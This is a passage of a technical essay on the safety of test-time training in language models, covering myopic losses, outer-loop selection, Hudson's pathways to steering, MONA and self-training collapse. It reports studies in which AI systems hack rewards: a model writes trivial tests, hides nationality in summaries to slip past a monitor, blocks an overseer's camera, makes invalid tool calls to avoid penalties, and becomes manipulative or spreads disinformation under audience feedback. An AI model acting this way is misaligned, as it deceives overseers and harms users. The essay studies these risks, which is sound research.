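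On RULER, a set of 13 long-context tasks, the method raised the average score of Llama-3.1-8B from 55.80 to 59.70. The paper also tested a version without the inverse matrix, which leaves only $RX^\top$. Apart from a constant factor, this is one plain gradient step on the fitting error, starting from no change. With this version, the average fell to 12.61 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 81.92 to 71.22 on Qwen3-4B. The step went much too far in the directions that came up most often in the prompt, which the inverse would have scaled down.

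One step broke a model that the full solution improved, which shows that a single update can change behavior a lot. It isn't evidence that a single step can teach a new strategy, because the resulting model was simply broken.

### Starting weights that are ready for the steps

In TTT-E2E, the outer loop chooses the starting weights so that the steps taken from them will work well. The argument from 128 small steps does not account for this.

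How much one inner-loop step changes a model's prediction can depend on the weights the outer loop has set. Suppose a model has two weights and predicts $c \times w$. The outer loop sets $c$, and the inner loop changes only $w$, starting from zero. The right answer is 6, the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.01. If $c = 1$, the gradient is −6, so one step moves $w$ to 0.06 and the prediction to 0.06. If $c = 10$, the gradient is −60, so one step moves $w$ to 0.6 and the prediction to 6, the right answer. Compared with $c = 1$, the weight moves ten times as far and the prediction a hundred times as far. If gradients are clipped to a maximum size of 6, $w$ moves by 0.06 in both cases, but the prediction still moves ten times as far when $c = 10$.

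The toy experiment by Tandon and colleagues shows the same thing in a language model, a Transformer without attention. On texts of 128 tokens, the updates barely helped when the starting weights came from ordinary training. When the weights came from an outer loop that took the updates into account, the model did almost as well as a Transformer with full attention. Both cases used the same architecture, update rule, and number of steps.

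Preparation isn't always necessary. In *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got large gains from 32 training steps on Qwen3 models without preparing them first. Their method, qTTT, reads a long text once and stores the attention keys and values, then trains only the matrices that produce the queries, using next-token prediction on random 128-token passages. For the model with 4 billion parameters, average scores rose by 12.6 and 14.1 points on parts of two long-context benchmarks.

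They explain the gains by how attention divides itself among tokens. If $m$ other tokens have scores within $\Delta$ of the relevant token's score, the relevant token gets at most

$$\frac{1}{1 + m e^{-\Delta}}$$

of the attention. Suppose there are 10,000 other tokens, all with the same score. If the relevant token leads them by 5, it gets about 1.5% of the attention, and if it leads by 10, it gets about 69%. A modest change to the query can therefore make a model notice something it had practically ignored. In one test, the model had to find an error in a bank's transaction log of 9,560 tokens. Compared with letting the model write out its reasoning, qTTT raised attention to the relevant tokens from 4% to 25% and accuracy from 1% to 8.4%. On logs of 512 tokens it did worse, with 28% accuracy instead of 36%.

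The evidence for qTTT is mixed. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* tested it on RULER with the same 32 steps, and three models improved by less than a point while Mistral-7B lost 4.71 points. That test used one learning rate throughout, whereas Bansal and colleagues picked the best one for each dataset. In their own tests on the short logs, raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0001 with the same number of steps cut accuracy from 28% to 4.2%. A few steps from ordinary weights can evidently help, but they seem to need careful tuning. TTT-NTP was more reliable, improving all four models, but it prepares the models first. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, was first trained on another 400 million tokens with the fast updates running.

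Preparation is a safety concern because the outer loop isn't limited to a small number of steps. It can take 160,000 steps to prepare the model so that the next 128 have a large effect. The model might already contain several ways of behaving, with the inner loop only switching it from one to another, which requires a much smaller change to its parameters than learning a new one. Something similar may explain why brief fine-tuning can change a model's behavior broadly.

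The outer loop in TTT-E2E trains the model only to predict text well while the updates run, so it should mostly prepare the model to pick up a text's subject and style quickly, including the style of a manipulative author. If the outer loop trained for something other than prediction, the same few steps could bring out whatever behavior scored well during that training.

### Would more steps be more dangerous?

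If few steps don't guarantee safety, it might still be true that more steps mean more danger. MesaNet is a good test, because it takes the inner optimization as far as it can go. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the single gradient step in the earlier example moved the weight from 0 to 1. MesaNet's layer would go straight to the best weight for the pairs together,

$$w = \frac{1 \times 2 + 2 \times 4}{1^2 + 2^2 + \lambda} = \frac{10}{5 + \lambda}$$

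where $\lambda$ is again a penalty on large weights. If the penalty is negligible, the weight is 2 and the prediction for 3 is 6. The real layer does this with matrices. It runs a solver called conjugate gradient, by default for 30 steps at every token. Over a text of 2,048 tokens that comes to 61,440 solver steps in each of the layer's parallel units (its heads). TTT-E2E would take two gradient steps on a text of that length.

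The extra steps bring a modest gain. Von Oswald and colleagues report that, at a billion parameters, MesaNet has a perplexity of 10.83 on held-out text, compared with 10.89 for Gated DeltaNet and 11.01 for DeltaNet, which takes one gradient step per token. On tests of recall from the context, MesaNet averaged 41.8%, compared with 39.5% for Gated DeltaNet and 52.3% for a Transformer. MesaNet did just as well when the solver stopped as soon as its error was small enough, which took about 9 steps on average instead of 30. Cutting every head to the same smaller number of steps did hurt performance, especially late in a text, where some of the problems become harder to solve.

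MesaNet is the most thorough optimizer among these systems, but it's hard to see why that would make it the most dangerous. It searches over linear maps from keys to values and scores them by how well they fit the tokens so far. This problem has one best solution, and further steps do nothing once the solver reaches it. If its objective were bad, however, MesaNet would optimize it just as thoroughly. Von Oswald and colleagues note that the outer loop discovers the objectives, so the outer loop is the place to look for a bad one.

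In other key-value layers, more steps can make the model worse. Liu and colleagues found that extra inner steps lowered the inner loss but hurt performance, while models retrained with gradient ascent did about as well as the originals. This held for images as well as text. An image classifier retrained with gradient ascent reached 79.61% accuracy, compared with 79.34% for the ordinary version.

Their theorem about a single step explains both results. Write the layer's small model as $f(x) = \phi(x)W$, where $\phi$ turns the input into a list of features and $W$ is the last matrix. A gradient step on a key $k$ adds $\phi(k)^\top g$ to $W$, where $g$ is $-\eta$ times the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. The output for a query $q$ is then

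$$\phi'(q)\,W + \big(\phi'(q)\cdot\phi(k)\big)\,g$$

where $\phi'$ is the feature map after the step. The first term uses the old matrix. The second adds $g$ in proportion to how closely the query's features match the key's, which is what linear attention does. If the layer takes one step per token, each token adds another term of this kind.

Gradient ascent reverses the sign of $g$, but the outer loop can undo this because it trains the matrices that $g$ depends on. Extra steps at test time reduce performance because they turn the layer into a different attention operation from the one the rest of the network trained with. MesaNet performs worse when it takes too few steps. In both cases the model does worse because it departs from what the outer loop prepared it for, and neither result is much evidence about danger.

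The theorem covers key-value layers that end in a linear layer with no bias term, so we can't use it to predict what extra steps would do in TTT-E2E. They might help, since TTT-E2E's inner loss is the one developers want to lower, or they might make the model overfit the latest batch.

Extra steps are more clearly dangerous when the score is a prediction of results. In the robot planners that Agrawal and colleagues tested, running gradient descent for longer found plans that scored better under the world model but weren't better in the simulator. Stopping early would have limited this problem. But a planner with only two options can choose the harmful one after a single comparison, as the coffee machine does.

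### What a step limit is good for

The bound $\eta N G$ limits how far the weights can move, regardless of what the loss measures. Suppose a developer replaced TTT-E2E's next-token loss with a REINFORCE update that rewards the model for persuading its readers, and kept $\eta$, $N$ and $G$ the same. The limit on weight movement would not change, but all 128 steps would now favor persuasion. A step limit therefore can't replace the distinction between fitting predictions and optimizing outcomes.

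A small number of steps can limit how far one text moves the weights, provided the developer also clips the gradients and resets the weights afterwards. This helps against drift, and against a hostile document that pushes the weights the same way in every batch. The adapted weights stay within a known distance of the starting weights, but with 88 million weights, a great many different models lie within that distance. To find out which of them the updates reach, a developer would have to run the updates on many texts, including hostile ones, and test the resulting model each time.

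## Does a local loss keep the system short-sighted?

A step limit would only slow down an update that favored persuading readers, and local losses may not prevent such an update either. Each loss in test-time training covers only one layer, one batch of text or one moment. But a system with two loops also has an outer loop, which may evaluate the model over a much longer stretch than any inner step does, so the updates could still favor something that helps only later.

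### Three meanings of "local"

A loss can be local to a layer. In the layer-wise form of test-time training, each layer takes steps on its own key-value loss without regard to the rest of the network. "Local" here describes where in the network the loss is measured, not whether the loss depends on the model's effects on the world. A single layer could take steps on a loss that measured how long users stayed on a website. TTT-E2E measures its loss at the end of the whole network, yet that loss depends only on received tokens. Whether a loss is local in this sense therefore has no bearing on steering.

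A loss can also be local to the present input, meaning it uses only data the model has already received. Prediction-fitting updates are local in this way, so their gradient has no steering term.

Finally, a loss can be local to the present time step. Researchers call a learner myopic if its score covers only the present step. In reinforcement learning, a reward that arrives $k$ steps later normally counts for $\gamma^k$ of its value, so developers make a learner myopic by setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to zero. A recommender that earns a reward for the next click is myopic, but its loss isn't local to the input, because the recommendation affects the click.

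Next-token prediction can train a model to prepare for later tokens, because ordinary training adds up the loss over a whole text and the gradient from later predictions runs back through attention to the computation on earlier tokens. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) shows with synthetic data that a Transformer can learn "pre-caching", computing something at one token that is useful only at later ones. On natural language, small models seemed to do little of this, and what they computed for the current token mostly happened to help later as well. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models.

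The post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that a model can think ahead in this way even though its training is "consequence-blind". A model may prepare for the next sentence, but in recorded text that sentence is the same whatever the model does. The post adds that this no longer holds when models train on text that AI systems wrote. Developers could prevent even the preparation by putting stop-gradients in the attention layers, so that training never adjusts an earlier computation to help a later one.

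### Present, revealed and pursued

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports the founding experiment on whether myopic learners stay myopic. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learning system's inputs caused by the system's own outputs. This can be desirable. For example, a collision alarm is meant to make drivers brake, which prevents the collisions it predicts and so makes its predictions false. Krueger and colleagues studied when a learner would exploit such a shift to improve its score without anyone intending it to.

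"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" distinguishes three senses in which a learner can have an incentive for a behavior. The incentive is *present* if the behavior would improve performance. It is *revealed* to the learner if the learner would learn the behavior at a rate above chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is *hidden*. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually performs the behavior.

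For example, suppose a developer judges a news recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks, and some users are harder to predict than others. Driving those harder-to-predict users away would raise the recommender's accuracy, so it has an incentive to do so. That incentive stays hidden if the training doesn't account for how recommendations affect who comes back. If the developer changes the training so that those effects count, the incentive is revealed, but the recommender may still not pursue it, perhaps because it can't learn which articles drive people away.

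Developers commonly hide incentives from models. For example, a model would score better on a test if it memorized the answers, so developers keep the test data out of training. The incentive remains, and a leak of the data would reveal it.

When a learner behaves well, it is hard to tell whether an incentive is hidden from the learner or the learner has just failed to exploit it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests" so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

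### Giving up accuracy now for an easier target later

The supervised test has no inputs and two targets, $y_1$ and $y_2$, both random with mean zero. The variance of $y_2$ is always 1. The variance of $y_1$ is $\sigma^2$, unless the learner's previous prediction for $y_2$ was above 0.5, in which case the variance is zero and the learner can predict $y_1$ perfectly. The loss is squared error.

The best prediction for the present step is zero for both targets, with an expected loss of $\sigma^2 + 1$. A learner that always predicts just over 0.5 for target 2 adds about $0.5^2 = 0.25$ to its loss on that target but removes the whole loss on target 1. If $\sigma^2$ is 1, its loss per step falls from 2 to about 1.25.

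Plain gradient descent doesn't find this trick, because the expected gradient for the second prediction is $2\hat y_2$, which pulls it toward zero. Even a gradient that accounted for the learner's influence on the variance would miss the trick, since the variance changes abruptly at a prediction of 0.5 and is constant on either side. A process that compared whole learners by their losses could find it.

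### A prisoner's dilemma against oneself

In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and on what it did the step before:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did before, defecting earns half a point more now but lowers the next step's reward by a full point. An agent that always defects therefore averages −1/2, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent with REINFORCE and a discount factor of zero. A myopic agent should defect, so defection is the behavior they wanted, and cooperation is a sign that the agent is giving up reward now to get more later.

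Plain learners passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. Every $T$ steps, the outer loop ranks the learners by their loss or reward on the last step, the same measure the inner loop uses. It then replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, including their weights, and randomly alters settings such as the learning rate.

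With this outer loop, many learners failed even though the loss, reward and discount factor stayed the same. They sacrificed accuracy on target 2 in the supervised test and cooperated in the game. Failures were more common with short intervals, which give the outer loop more chances to act, and with large populations, which are more likely to contain an unusual learner worth copying.

### Two ways the outer loop undoes myopia

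One explanation is that the outer loop works over a longer period than the inner loop. If the interval is ten steps, a learner that has cooperated throughout earns 0 on the last step, and one that has defected throughout earns −1/2. The outer loop therefore copies learners that still cooperate, even though every inner step pushes them toward defection. To check this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE on the summed reward of each interval. Learners still cooperated, but only when the interval was longer than one step.

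Population-based training caused cooperation even with an interval of one step, where the outer loop uses only a single reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happens because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, so cooperators tend to collect the better rewards in the bottom row of the table.

In an example adapted from theirs, five agents all cooperate and earn 0 until agent 1 switches to defecting. It earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over agent 2. On the next step, agent 2 earns 1/2, because the last move in its own copy of the game was cooperation, but agent 1 now earns −1/2. A step later both defectors earn −1/2 while the three cooperators earn 0, and the outer loop begins to copy cooperators over the defectors. Within a few more steps everyone is cooperating again. The outer loop favored cooperation without looking ahead, because agents that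 cooperate now tend to have cooperated on the previous step, which raises their current payoff. This resembles the evidential way of choosing beliefs that Greaves discussed.

The same correlation can mislead a single learner with no outer loop. Q-learning with a discount factor of zero keeps a running average of the reward each action has earned and usually takes the action with the higher average. In this experiment it acted at random 10% of the time. If the two rows of the table were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the agent would defect. But the agent's past actions determine which row it is in. While it mostly cooperates, cooperating earns close to 0. An occasional random defection earns 1/2 and raises the average for defecting. Once that average is higher, the agent defects several times in a row, earns −1/2 for each defection after the first, and goes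 back to cooperating.

In three of the five runs Krueger and colleagues plot in the main paper, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Of 30 runs altogether, ten failed in this way, and the failures persisted over 50,000 steps. But they occurred only when the agent started with one artificial memory of a bad reward for defecting and its first state set to cooperation. Without that start, it always learned to defect. The Q-learning result is therefore much weaker evidence than the one from population-based training, although it shows that a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee myopic behavior.

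### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which runs several learners, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. A learner that cooperates then improves the next step for the rival that takes its place, so the outer loop is less likely to copy the cooperator.

In both tests, context swapping brought the unwanted behavior down to nearly the level of plain learners. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also stopped Q-learning from ever settling into mostly cooperating.

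It didn't work in a more complicated setting, a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small network predicts which article a user will click, and its prediction determines which article appears at the top. Seeing a topic at the top makes that type of user more interested in it. Users who like the top article also become more likely to return, and the others less likely. Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that any recommender changes its users, to see if an outer loop would make the changes larger.

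With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests moved further overall. Higher accuracy alone might have caused these larger changes, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Population-based training caused less change than plain training below 60% accuracy and more change above it, so a test on a weak model could miss the problem. These results held only for some settings of the simulation, for instance when the user mix changed faster than people's interests did.

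Context swapping had no significant effect on these shifts when combined with population-based training, and mostly slowed learning without it. The copies of the simulation diverge as their users change, so a learner that moves between them keeps encountering users who need different predictions. Real groups of users differ in the same way, so the recommender result is more relevant to deployed systems than the success in the two tests.

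### Recorded text and live results

The outer loop in TTT-E2E accounts for how early updates affect later losses. In a text of three batches, the loss on the last batch is $\ell_3(W_2)$, and $W_2$ depends on the update made after the first batch. The outer gradient therefore gives that update credit for making the third batch easier to predict. In the prisoner's dilemma, an outer loop that also accounted for later effects revealed the incentive to cooperate.

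Here the outer loop reveals no incentive to change the text, because the model cannot change it. Tandon and colleagues average the loss over a fixed set of training sequences, so the third batch of a text is the same whatever the model did with the first. The outer loop can therefore reward an early update only for preparing the weights for what comes next. This protection lasts only as long as the developer trains the outer loop on recorded text.

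Suppose a developer compares two sets of starting weights, A and B, for a chatbot that trains itself on its conversations. On recorded conversations, A has a loss of 2.00 and B has a loss of 2.02, so the developer keeps A. But B's replies happen to lead people to write more predictable messages. If the developer instead compares their losses on live users, A might again score 2.00 while B scores 1.90. The developer would then keep B, although B is worse at predicting any given message. Both comparisons use the same loss function and the same inner updates.

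Training on live data alone doesn't have this effect, because ordinary gradient steps on logged conversations still lack the steering term. The incentive is revealed when a process scores versions of the model, or their outputs, by what happened after people used them.

Companies already train on such scores. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer. Cursor deploys a version, turns users' responses into rewards, updates all the weights and can release a new version about every five hours. In live comparisons, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

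Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command), so Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues counted invalid calls as failures and changed the reward to stop the decline in edits.

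The broken calls are a small case of auto-induced distributional shift, because the model's outputs changed which examples reached its training. This required only a reward that depended on what happened in use, not a discount factor or a hidden planner. Cursor noticed the fall in editing through its monitoring, and neither problem involved manipulating users. But if flattering replies also made people less likely to complain, the same process would reinforce them.

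Even a product that sounds like a pure predictor can be trained on behavior it influences. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a model that predicts a programmer's next action and shows it as a suggestion. Cursor trains the model on whether people accept its suggestions, and people may accept an action they would not otherwise have taken.

### Hudson's four pathways

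Population-based training is one of several ways in which a predictor could come to steer without anyone running a gradient through its influence. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four:

1. The model runs a search, built in or learned, and chooses its prediction by expected score.
2. Some other selection pressure acts on models, such as population-based training or economic competition.
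3. The model trains only on historical data, then generalizes to a setting where it can influence the outcome.
4. Developers produce powerful models by a process other than gradient-based updating.

Hudson's example of the harm is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it, so no prediction matches the risk that results from it. If a predictor takes gradient steps, its prediction keeps crossing the threshold, rising toward 90% while patients go without extra care and falling once they start to get it. A predictor that chooses the prediction with the lowest expected squared error predicts exactly 70%, so none of these patients get extra care. Its expected loss is $0.2^2 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.13$, compared with about 0.41 for a prediction just above 70%.

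Hudson proposes asking two or more predictors for a separate prediction for each action the hospital might take, and scoring the predictors against each other. If an action makes outcomes easier to predict, all the predictors benefit equally, so none of them gains by steering the hospital toward it. Models trained this way in a toy environment did not learn to manipulate the choice, and models that had already learned to manipulate it stopped.

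The pathway from historical data is the hardest to rule out for TTT-E2E. Its outer loop trains on recordings, but people then use the model in live conversations, where its replies affect what comes next. Training neither rewarded nor penalized exploiting that influence, because the situation never came up, so we can't tell from the form of the loss how the model will generalize to it. The pathway through competition is easier to foresee, since a company that offers several versions of a model will tend to keep the one that customers return to.

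### Evidence from language models

Nobody seems to have published results of the prisoner's dilemma test on a large language model. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS*, a post by one of the test's inventors, explains why the results would be hard to interpret. The test evaluates learning algorithms, so applying it to a finished model requires giving the model a goal. If the goal comes from a prompt, the model may cooperate only because it is imitating a person who would. The post suggests fine-tuning the model on the game with myopic rewards instead, and says that cooperation after that would be fairly strong evidence that the model is dangerous. But the 2020 paper is probably in the training data, so a capable model might recognize the test and defect.

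There is better evidence on what models learn when the reward openly depends on people's reactions. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, and some learned manipulative strategies aimed at particular users, which standard evaluations may not detect. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimized models to win over simulated audiences:

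| Setting | Gain | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. The audiences were simulated, so the effects may differ in size with real ones. The incentive was explicit, since approval was the reward. But the results do suggest that competition, the second pathway on Hudson's list, would select for manipulation.

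*Value Leakage* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a finished model's answers depend on their effects. It asks a model to estimate, for example, the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt mentions that the user will donate to a good cause if the estimate is above some threshold or, in another version, below it. The number of spots is the same in both versions, but many models shifted their estimates toward the side that triggered the donation, often without disclosing it. Some of this may be a wish to please the user, because Claude models also shifted their estimates, though less, when the estimate decided only whether the user or a friend would pick the charity.

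The result shows that the consequences of a model's estimate can influence that estimate within a single answer, even with no reward at stake in the conversation. It doesn't show that a loss on recorded text produces steering, because these models had gone through much more than next-token training. If a developer added test-time training to such a model, the inner updates would stay local, but the system would still sometimes slant its answers according to their consequences.

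Some developers lengthen the horizon on purpose. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) introduces LaMer, which trains an agent over several attempts at a task and gives actions in early attempts credit for rewards in later ones. With a discount of 0.5 between attempts, a first attempt that earns nothing gets a credit of 0.75 if the next two earn 1 each. This encourages useful exploration, but if an attempt could leave lasting changes in the environment, the same credit would also reward the agent for making changes that increase its later rewards.

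### Short-sightedness by design

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried the opposite. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use myopic training to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of actions that its designers would not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for all the rewards that follow. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) gives it credit only for the immediate reward $r^I$ and for an overseer's approval $r^A$:

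$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a\ \big[\,r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\,\big]$$

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, so a myopically trained agent can still learn to carry out long plans if the overseer can see how each step helps.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings. In one, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, whether or not they were thorough. Ordinary reinforcement learning passed the later reward for passing back to the earlier step, so the model learned to write trivial tests. Its measured reward was higher than under MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests. (To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer.)

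In another setting, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided each one from the rewritten text. In the synthetic data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more favorably for some nationalities, and a monitor that penalized mentions of nationality rarely penalized these summaries. With MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

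In the remaining setting, an agent pushes a box into a hole on a grid while a camera watches. The camera ends the game after one box, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses the original study's released data to report a reward hacking rate of 91.5% after ordinary training. Under MONA, the rate was zero, and the agent did what its designers intended 99.9% of the time.

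These results depend on where the approval comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model then made, the model again learned to covertly signal nationality through the summary's tone. The frozen copy acted on that tone, which produced a good result and therefore a high approval. To prevent this, an overseer has to judge whether a plan looks good without checking how it turned out, which gives up a lot of useful information.

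A system trained with MONA also misses strategies that work for reasons no overseer understands. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have found Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as flattering a user or fooling the overseer about the present action. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where they think better monitoring is enough, but they think MONA may become necessary for much more capable ones.

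A practical overseer would probably be a trained model, and Heath tested this in a small pilot. With the best learned overseer, the agent did no reward hacking, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, which also left it few chances to cheat. The agent may have been undertrained, since Heath's runs used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original.

MONA is still outcome optimization, because the approval depends on predicted results. The overseer makes these predictions, so the agent gets no credit for results the overseer failed to foresee. Krueger and colleagues' experiments suggest how a developer could accidentally lose this benefit. Suppose a developer trains twenty agents with MONA and keeps the one that earns the most over whole episodes. If one of them has learned by chance to block the camera, it will earn the most, and the developer will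 pick it.

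## Does the model really lack access to its environment?

Another reason people give for not worrying about test-time training, that a model adjusting its own weights has no way to act, is usually true only of the inner loop, the part of the system that updates the weights. A gradient step in TTT-E2E receives about a thousand tokens and changes some weights, but it can't select different tokens, look something up or test a sentence on a reader. The rest of the system usually has plenty of access to the environment. People read the model's answers, programs run the commands it writes, and their responses come back to the model as new text.

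*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines test-time learning as a deployed model updating itself from the inputs it encounters and, when available, from external feedback by users, tools or the environment. A model without such feedback can still interact with its environment, because a user's next message counts as an input and depends on the model's last reply.

A model can have an environment without anyone else in it. *Double Preconditioning (DoPr)* (2026) treats ordinary text generation as a feedback loop between a model and its own output. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the environment adds that token to the text.

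### Once around the loop

Suppose a programmer uses an assistant with test-time training:

1. The assistant trains on the session so far.
2. With its new weights, it writes a command that deletes a folder.
3. The programmer's computer runs the command.
4. Another program can't find its files and prints an error message, which goes to the assistant.
5. The assistant trains on the error message, and this affects the next command it writes.

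In symbols, with $y_t$ for the output, $E$ for the way the outside world responds, and $x_{t+1}$ for the new input:

$$y_t \sim \pi_{W_t}, \qquad x_{t+1} \sim E(y_t), \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,\nabla_W\, \ell(W_t; x_{t+1})$$

The assistant's output affects its own training data through $E$, so $x_{t+1}$ depends on $W_t$. The gradient treats $x_{t+1}$ as a constant and does not differentiate through $E$. Every update here is therefore a prediction-fitting update.

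A model with frozen weights is also in a feedback loop with its environment, because the error message enters its context. Test-time training also lets the message change the weights, and that change lasts after the message has left the attention window.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *No Time Like the Present*, built such a loop on purpose. Their language-model agents did household tasks in a text simulation called ALFWorld, or repaired software. Every five steps, the agent updated a small set of added weights with one gradient step on next-token prediction, and it kept these weights until the end of the task. The training text was the agent's own latest message, the environment's latest reply, or a summary of progress. Even the environment's replies depend on the agent's actions, since an agent that repeatedly opens the same drawer gets the same reply each time.

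This makes it easy for an agent to get stuck repeating a failed action, because training on each repetition makes another more likely. Early in failed episodes, the training text began to overlap heavily with earlier training text. Wang and colleagues therefore gave less weight to repeated phrases: a token in a phrase that had already appeared $f$ times got a weight of $1/(1+f)$, down to a minimum. A 9-billion-parameter model succeeded on 50.7% of household tasks without any updates, 53.1% when trained on its own messages, and 55.7% when this training also used the reweighting. The standard errors are between one and two points, so the gain from reweighting alone is uncertain.

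### Training on its own text

TTT-E2E's output can change the model's weights, even without tools or users. When the model writes, it takes a gradient step on its own tokens only after they fill a batch of 1K, then continues with the new weights.

Tandon and colleagues tested this by giving the model 8K tokens from a book and having it write another 8K. The result was more predictable to a separate language model than text from a full-attention Transformer, and about 20 samples looked reasonable to the researchers. They used a repetition penalty, a common setting that discourages a model from reusing tokens. They called the evaluation limited, and it allowed only about eight updates on the model's own text.

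We saw earlier that if a model writes token A with probability $p$ and token B otherwise, its updates on its own text cancel out on average. Each update still moves the weights, by an amount that depends on $p$. If a step adjusts the scores that determine the two probabilities, the log-odds of A rise by $2\eta(1-p)$ after an A and fall by $2\eta p$ after a B. At $p = 0.5$, every step moves the log-odds by $\eta$. At $p = 0.99$, 99 steps in 100 move them by only $0.02\eta$, and the other moves them back by almost $2\eta$. The probabilities change quickly while the text is varied and slowly once it is monotonous, so over a long run the model spends most of its time producing monotonous text, even though no update rewards it for doing so.

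The usual way of sampling text adds a bias. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95 keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.95 and excludes the rest. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.36 and 0.04. The model never writes the third, so training on its own text keeps making that token less likely. With a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, nucleus sampling nearly always excludes some.

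*Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (Luo, Li and Ghanem, 2026) reports the longer experiment. The model read 8K tokens of a book, then wrote 105 batches of 1K tokens each. At intervals, the researchers paused it, measured its loss on later passages from the real book, and restored its state so the measurement would not affect the run. In comparison runs, the model read its own text in the same way but discarded each update.

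Keeping the updates made the model worse at predicting the book than discarding them. It raised the loss by 3.01 nats (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms) for a 125-million-parameter model, 6.00 for a 760-million-parameter model and 0.40 for the 3-billion-parameter model. An increase of 3.01 nats means that the model typically assigns the correct token about a twentieth of the probability it would otherwise have assigned. Over the length that Tandon and colleagues tested, runs that kept the updates and runs that discarded them had similar losses.

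The text also became extremely repetitive. On a measure of repeated four-token sequences, the 125-million-parameter model's text scored 99% at the end, compared with 2% when the model discarded its updates. Sampling from the full vocabulary instead of nucleus sampling roughly halved the increase in loss, to 1.45 nats, but the loss was still rising at the end.

### Where the damage comes from

Luo and colleagues found that the quality of machine-written text explains little of the damage. In one version of the experiment, a frozen copy of the model wrote all the text while a separate copy trained on it. The learner made as many updates on machine-written text as before, but it could no longer affect what it would train on next. This removed more than 98% of the damage at both sizes they tested. The learner's weights even moved further from their starting point than in the closed loop, which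 is more evidence that distance alone is a poor measure of harm.

They also saved degraded text from some runs and gave it to models that hadn't written it. Reading this text without updating raised a 125-million-parameter model's loss on real text by 1.61 nats, because the degraded text was still in its attention window. When the model also updated on the degraded text and kept those updates, its loss rose by another 2.27 nats.

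The conflict appears even in a single update. In the closed loop, keeping one update lowered the loss on the text it came from by 0.035 nats on average but raised the loss on the next real passage by 0.038. That increase grew from 0.006 early in the run to 0.113 late in it. Most late cases showed little harm, however. In a related test on saved text, only 12 of 72 late cases raised the loss by more than half a nat, and these came from four of the 24 original runs. A developer who checked a handful of runs could easily miss the problem.

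The problem also occurs outside TTT-E2E. Luo and colleagues used Adam to update the existing weights of Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model. At the higher of two learning rates, its loss on real text rose by 1.23 nats. Updating the weights the same way on real text lowered the loss by 0.17 nats.

None of this requires a steering term. The updates didn't push toward repetitive text, and no gradient passed through their influence on later text. The model still ended up writing repetitively because each update affected the text for the next one.

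### A little outside evidence

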